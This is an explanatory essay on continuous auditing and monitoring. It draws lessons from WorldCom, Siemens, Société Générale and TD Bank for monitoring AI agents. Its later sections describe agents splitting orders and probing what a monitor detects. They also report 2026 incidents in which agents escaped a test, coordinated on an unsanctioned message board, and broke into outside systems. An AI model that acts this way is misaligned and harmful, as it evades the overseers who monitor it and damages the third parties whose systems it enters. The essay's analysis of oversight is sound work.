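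Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and publish nothing for a year. The wording also mixes running the daily monitoring with judging whether it works, two jobs that accountants have learned to separate. If the external auditor runs the monitoring, someone else will have to judge it.

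Public overseers need independence too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had asked officials at the US government's centre for AI safety, which is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. The White House also negotiated the companies' commitments, so it has an interest in those commitments appearing to succeed. An assessment by staff who report to the White House would therefore be less convincing, even if every finding were correct.

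### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, who develop the system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it, must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 also requires providers to run *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use and whether it still meets the Act's requirements.

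Post-market monitoring is the legal duty closest to continuous monitoring, and the company that sells the system carries it out. Authorities can demand the logs, but the Act does not require an outsider to hold a copy. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for an auditor who comes once a year. A company that kept January's logs only that long would be free to delete them in July, before a year-end audit began.

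The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An agent that buys office chairs would probably not count as high-risk even then, so its owner will have to decide how long to keep the logs and who should hold them.

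## Failures that continuous monitoring did not prevent

For most of its history, few companies used continuous auditing, and it couldn't stop fraud at those that didn't. This isn't obvious from the surveys. In June 2006, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2006) announced that half of the US companies it had surveyed used continuous auditing techniques, up from 35% a year earlier. Alles, Tostes and colleagues took this figure, and the 76,000 results that a Google search for the term then produced, as signs that the method was coming into practical use.

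### How many companies used it

According to the announcement, 31% of the remaining companies planned to start, but the figure is almost certainly 31% of all the companies surveyed. Compliance Week reports from the same survey that 81% of 392 companies had a continuous auditing process or planned one, which matches the 50% already using it plus 31%. If the 31% applied only to the remaining companies, the total would be about 66%.

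According to CFO magazine, 41% of these companies' continuous auditing processes were entirely manual, 56% mixed manual and automated work, and 3% were fully automated. Three percent of the 196 companies (half of 392) is about six. PricewaterhouseCoopers itself acknowledged that many of the efforts were manual and "not necessarily 'continuous'".

The next year's survey found fewer manual programmes, but the share of companies with a fully implemented one fell from 13% to 11%, as reported by Oringel (2007), in *PwC Publishes 2007 Internal Audit Survey*. Oringel, who sold software for this work, thought companies might have learned what a real programme involves. Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta (2012), in *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation*, compared later surveys by the accounting firms KPMG and Grant Thornton and added one of their own:

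| Survey | Fully working | Partly built |
|---|---|---|
| PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2006 | 13% | 37% |
| KPMG, 2010 | 7% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton, 2011 | 33% for both together | |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011 | 21% | 22% |

The surveys asked different people, so the table can't show a trend. Gonzalez and colleagues sent theirs to 9,013 accountants and got 210 usable replies. People with a system to describe were probably more likely to answer. Even so, they concluded that companies were mostly experimenting and running pilots. Compact's *Continuous Auditing & Continuous Monitoring (CA/CM)* reports a survey of 718 people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, in which 83% had considered continuous auditing or monitoring, but only 9% had both in place across their organisations.

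Much of the gap comes from how continuous auditing is defined. The IIA's definition once included any method of auditing "on a more continuous or continual basis", without saying how much more, and some practitioners applied the term to anything they did more often than every three months. By that standard, reviewing the purchase ledger by hand every two months is continuous auditing. Vasarhelyi, who used the term for audits done immediately or soon after the event, told CFO magazine that the real prevalence of continuous auditing was "limited".

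Outside auditors did even less. In *Providing Continuous Assurance*, Kocken and Hulstijn (2017) said they knew of no audit firm that offered a service called "continuous assurance". One obstacle was that professional standards require a written report for assurance, and nobody wants a constant stream of reports.

### Why projects stalled

The field's founding example also seems to have stalled. In 2002, CFO magazine reported that AT&T had tested its Continuous Process Audit System for four years but never implemented it, partly because other departments objected that it was monitoring rather than auditing. That report is hard to reconcile with Vasarhelyi's 1996 account of tests that ran every day, unless the auditors' daily use was the trial.

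Most companies never tried continuous auditing. Of the respondents in Gonzalez and colleagues' survey who had no plans for it, 76% had not looked into it. Far fewer cited a lack of expertise (20%), money (17%) or technology (15%). In Compact's survey, the most common barrier was not knowing what tools were available, which 69% named. Companies also struggled to put a value on the benefits.

Three companies that did start told CFO magazine about more practical problems. At American Electric Power, a US electricity company, the programme ran for about three years before it had much success. The auditors did not know which data to analyse first and struggled to explain what an automated test should look for. The audit director eventually won them over by automating Sarbanes-Oxley tests, which they disliked doing by hand.

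Microsoft's audit director expected staff resistance, which did occur, but was surprised by how hard it was to combine data from different systems. The audit department solved the data problem by hiring one of the company's own product developers. It then found that business units asked for reports on exceptions and did nothing with them. It now hands over a test only after the unit has named someone to deal with the exceptions and someone more senior to take over if that person doesn't.

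### Four places where a monitor can fail

Microsoft's unread reports and AT&T's abandoned system both left violations unstopped, but a better test would have helped neither company. It is useful to sort failures by how far the evidence got:

| Stage | How it could happen with the purchasing agent | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | The agent buys chairs through a browser that nobody connected to the monitor | Connect the browser or remove it |
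| Seen but not flagged | The monitor records two $900 orders but tests each one separately | Write a test that adds them up |
| Flagged but not pursued | A reviewer accepts the note "replacement for damaged desk" and closes the alert | Require evidence the agent can't write |
| Pursued but not acted on | The reviewer proves that the agent split the order, and the purchasing manager changes nothing | Let someone else stop the agent |

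A failure at one stage can hide weaknesses at the others. If each of the four stages worked 80% of the time, independently of the rest, only 41% of violations would be remedied. Perfecting one stage would raise that to only 51%.

Moving a failure from one stage to another can also look like an improvement. Hospital Corporation of America, a US hospital chain, tested for employees who worked far more than full-time hours, because tired nurses make mistakes. At first the test flagged anyone more than 30% over, which produced a huge list, and hospitals told the auditors that such hours were common. The auditors raised the limit to 50%, and managers found the shorter list more useful. But the test no longer flags a nurse who works 40% over, and that nurse is just as tired when many colleagues work the same hours.

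### WorldCom's prepaid capacity

WorldCom, a large US telephone company, made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), by the board committee that investigated the entries, gives an unusually full record of who saw what.

The largest group of entries concerned *line costs*, the fees for carrying calls and data over other companies' networks. A company must count these running costs as an expense immediately. From early 2001, WorldCom's finance staff *capitalised* some of them, recording them as assets as though the company had bought equipment. That reduced the quarter's expenses and raised its profit. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had directed the entries, which were labelled "prepaid capacity".

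| Quarter | Line costs capitalised | Reaction among accounting staff |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2001 | $544 million | The manager who booked the entries had no concerns |
| Second, 2001 | $560 million | An analyst traced the costs, and colleagues began to voice concern |
| Third, 2001 | $743 million | Staff expected the entry and asked when it would come |
| Fourth, 2001 | $841 million | A manager refused to allocate the amount to lines of business |
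| First, 2002 | $818 million | Several people refused to take part |

The amounts total $3,506 million. Without the last one, WorldCom would have reported a quarterly loss of $578 million instead of a profit of $240 million.

WorldCom's internal auditors generally did not examine financial reporting until 2002, so the case is an example of an accounting system without continuous auditing, not of continuous auditing that failed. The evidence still got stuck at two of the four stages.

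At first the auditors could not see the capitalised line costs. In July 2001, David Myers, the controller, learned that Internal Audit was reviewing line costs and told the employee in charge of system security to keep the auditors out of the area that showed head-office adjustments. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, also asked for access to the general ledger and repeatedly failed to get it. When Andersen planned to examine the account that held the first two quarters' capitalised costs, staff moved them elsewhere. They split the $544 million into ten assets of $54.4 million each, apart from a small remainder, and the $560 million into twelve assets in three accounts. The purchasing agent's two lots of six chairs are a smaller example of the same method.

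In December 2001, a chart prepared for a routine internal audit showed $2.3 billion of capital spending under "Corporate", about a third of the company's total for the first three quarters. Glyn Smith, an audit manager, noticed the figure and asked what kinds of projects it included. The committee could not establish what answer he got, but someone then cut the figure to $204 million. The final audit report gave $174 million, with a footnote saying that it left out "line costs", among other things. The audit was about operations, and nobody pursued the question into the accounts.

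Anyone with access to the accounting system could easily find the entries. In spring 2002, an operations director who got into the system for another project found them within minutes. Gene Morse of Internal Audit also found one quickly. He told the Journal of Accountancy that he traced a $500 million entry back through four or five accounts to one of $1.7 billion, which covered the third and fourth quarters of 2001. That is more than the $1,584 million in the table because the fourth-quarter entry was $941 million until staff moved $100 million of it elsewhere.

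Sullivan asked to postpone the audit, but Cynthia Cooper, the head of Internal Audit, continued it. WorldCom disclosed the fraud on June 25, 2002, less than a month after the auditors had first heard the term "prepaid capacity". By then the chief executive had resigned and another accounting firm had replaced Andersen. It isn't clear that the auditors would have succeeded a year earlier.

### Would a continuous test have caught it?

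Kuhn and Sutton argued in *Learning from WorldCom* (2006) that continuous tests designed around entries like these would have given early warning. This is convincing for the capitalised line costs, because a test for manual entries that move a large amount from an expense account to an asset account is easy to write. Hospital Corporation of America had such a test, and its audit director told CFO magazine that when somebody records as an asset what was previously an expense, "we want to know why".

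The choice of test would have mattered, though. A test for large entries without supporting documents would have raised many alarms, because such entries were normal at WorldCom. The manager who booked the first capitalisation often made entries of between $500 million and $1 billion without any detailed support.

Even the right test would have covered less than half of the problem. The capitalised $3,506 million was 48% of the $7,329 million of improper line-cost reductions that investigators found, and 38% of the $9,250 million of all improper entries. Most of the rest of the line-cost fraud consisted of releasing *accruals*, money set aside for bills that had not yet arrived. Releasing an accrual is proper if the bills turn out lower than expected. A test can flag a large release after the end of a quarter, but someone then has to find out whether the money was still needed.

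The value of an alert would also have depended on who received it. Internal Audit reported in most respects to Sullivan, and Myers could cut off its access to the ledger with one instruction. This was management override, and Cullinan and Sutton argue in *Defrauding the Public Interest* that such fraud is harder to detect because a company's control systems do not oversee top management. A continuous test would probably have exposed the entries in April 2001 if its alerts had gone to the board's audit committee or the outside auditors. If the alerts had gone only to the finance department, Sullivan would have learned which kind of entry to avoid.

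### Bribery at Siemens

Siemens earned its reputation in accounting research as a pioneer of continuous monitoring during the same years in which it made the payments behind one of the largest bribery cases ever. In its December 2008 complaint, the US Securities and Exchange Commission counted at least 4,283 bribes between March 2001 and September 2007, worth about $1.4 billion in total, or roughly $330,000 each on average. Employees used sham consulting contracts, secret funds and "cash desks", where they could collect large amounts in banknotes. Some managers signed their approval on sticky notes so that they could remove the signatures later.

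The 2006 pilot ran during this period, but it checked only control settings and was never meant to find bribes. An authorised manager can approve an invoice for consulting that nobody did without changing any setting. The bribery is therefore a failure at the first stage (not seen), and it can't be used to judge how well the pilot did its own job. It does show that an investor in 2006 would have learned little from hearing that Siemens had continuous monitoring.

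After the scandal, Siemens installed software from a company called ACL to test its purchases and payments. Treasury & Risk reported that the project covered 1,300 business units in 190 countries and drew data from 800 SAP systems and 500 others, and that more than 250 units had the software by September 2008. An ACL vice president suggested that such software might have prevented the scandal. This claim comes from the vendor and is only partly plausible, because payment tests can find a consultant with a new bank account and no contract, but they can't trace cash after it leaves a cash desk.

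Compact describes another company, which it does not name, that did the same. The company had paid about €14 million in bribes between 2002 and 2005 and then a fine of €150 million. It built 40 controls for purchasing and payment. The system detected many irregularities, but most were human errors, not fraud. The results could mean that the investigation and dismissals had ended the bribery, or that the tests were better at finding mistakes than bribes.

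The design was better suited to handling mistakes than deliberate violations. Some alerts went to the person whose action had triggered them, and that person had to explain them. A second person, often the first person's boss, reviewed the explanation, and overdue alerts went up as far as the chief financial officer. This process is efficient for a mistyped bank account number but gives much less protection against a bribe that the boss knows about.

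### Société Générale's accepted excuses

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale announced that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly built up bets of about €50 billion on European share indexes. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing them. After subtracting €1.5 billion that Kerviel had gained and hidden in 2007, it reported a net loss of €4.9 billion.

Kerviel hid the bets by recording fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so that the total risk looked small. A check with the supposed other party would have exposed the fictitious trades, so Kerviel cancelled them before a check was due and entered new ones.

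Société Générale's back office and risk staff ran its trading controls, which were not continuous auditing in the accounting sense. *Mission Green*, the bank's internal inspection report of May 2008, found that these controls had raised more than 70 alerts connected with Jérôme Kerviel's trading since 2006. The derivatives exchange Eurex also wrote to the bank in November 2007 with questions about his trading. Kerviel usually said that there had been a mistake, or that another trade would put things right, and corrected the entry. The staff mostly followed their procedures, which didn't require them to check whether his explanation was true.

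This is the clearest example here of a failure at the third stage. Bad luck is a poor explanation for so many failed reviews. If each reviewer had independently had a 90% chance of accepting a false excuse, the chance of 70 in a row doing so would be about 0.06%, so the reviews can't have been independent. Each department looked at its own discrepancy and had nothing left to pursue once Kerviel had removed it, and nobody had the job of asking why one trader needed so many corrections.

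The second stage also failed, because the bank had no specific control on cancelled or changed trades, which the method depended on. A company with AI agents could count the alerts that each agent has explained away and treat the fifth in a month as an exception in itself, even if all five explanations were plausible. It should also check the actions that agents cancel. An agent that withdraws an order after an alert may have corrected a mistake, or it may be learning what the monitor detects.

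### The 92% that TD Bank did not monitor

TD Bank's US business pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. The law requires banks to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the government. This is continuous monitoring by management, with the same components as the accountants' systems but a different purpose.

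According to the US Department of Justice, TD Bank's automated monitoring system left out all domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts, most cheques and several other transaction types. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023.

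Most of the volume was therefore at the first stage, not seen, because of a deliberate decision. Managers knew of gaps in the programme but kept its budget flat while the bank grew. Full coverage would have been expensive, since the system would have had to examine about 12.5 times as much volume. If the additional transactions had raised alerts at the same rate, the bank would also have needed about 12.5 times as many investigators.

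But the missing coverage doesn't explain everything. One network brought large amounts of cash into branches, where employees could see it. Some of them recognised it as money laundering and told one another so in writing. The deposits continued anyway, so better software would only have added another warning.

TD could truthfully have reported that software monitored its transactions around the clock. A company that makes the same claim about its AI agents should also list what the monitor leaves out, because a high coverage rate can be misleading. For example, a monitor could check 99% of an agent's actions and miss all of its bank transfers.

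### Three agent incidents of 2026

The record for AI agents is shorter than for WorldCom or TD Bank, and much of it comes from the companies whose agents misbehaved. It is enough to firmly classify only one of the three cases.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them (58%) had joined the attack. OpenAI's monitor of the agents' reasoning was not running, so at least for that monitor, this was a failure at the first stage. Even if OpenAI is right that the monitor would have given early warning, a warning covers only the first two stages. A monitor that judged agents one at a time might have raised hundreds of alerts about a single event, and nobody can know how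 quickly the security team would have understood them.

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in these four cases, so anyone who read the transcripts should have found them fairly easy to interpret.

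The cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating in August occurred in the activity that its monitor sampled at 0.2%, so the monitor probably read little of them at the time. Anthropic found the fourth incident only later, in stored transcripts. The failures therefore most likely occurred at the first stage, but the low sampling rate doesn't prove that the monitor skipped these particular tasks. If it read part of one and raised no alert, that failure was at the second stage, so it is best not to assign these incidents to a stage.

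The third case is even less settled. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

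Those dates fit two different failures. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, its monitoring had missed it or nobody had pursued the alert, and the company needs better detection. If it knew in June, detection had worked but the company failed to tell the people affected. In that case, a better monitor would not have shortened the three months in which the government was unaware of the breach. Companies could prevent this uncertainty by publishing, for each incident, when the agent acted, when a monitor first flagged it, when a person first read the alert, and when the company told the people affected.

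### The frauds that nobody hears about

All these cases became public because something went badly wrong. If a test had flagged WorldCom's first entry in April 2001 and the audit committee had reversed it the same week, there would have been no investigation and no 2003 report. A company that catches an employee inflating invoices usually has little reason to announce it.

Public failures can't show how often monitoring works. Suppose 100 companies with continuous auditing each face one serious fraud, and the monitoring stops 90 of the frauds. The public would hear about the ten it missed, and a collection of those ten cases would make monitoring look useless. The public would also hear about ten frauds if only ten monitored companies had faced one and the monitoring had stopped none.

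Hindsight also distorts the individual cases. How badly the more than 70 alerts about Kerviel reflect on the bank depends on how many its other traders had. His total would hardly have stood out if a typical trader had 60 in the same period, but if a typical trader had five, somebody should have noticed by the end of the first year.

A better measurement would compare similar operations with and without monitoring. Siemens came close to such a comparison in September 2008, when about a fifth of its 1,300 units had the new payment tests and the rest were still waiting for them. If the company had chosen the order at random and auditors had checked a random sample of payments in both groups, the difference between the groups would have been good evidence of what the tests prevented. A company that introduces a monitor for its AI agents one department at a time could do this at little extra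 cost, provided it also checks departments that don't have the monitor yet.
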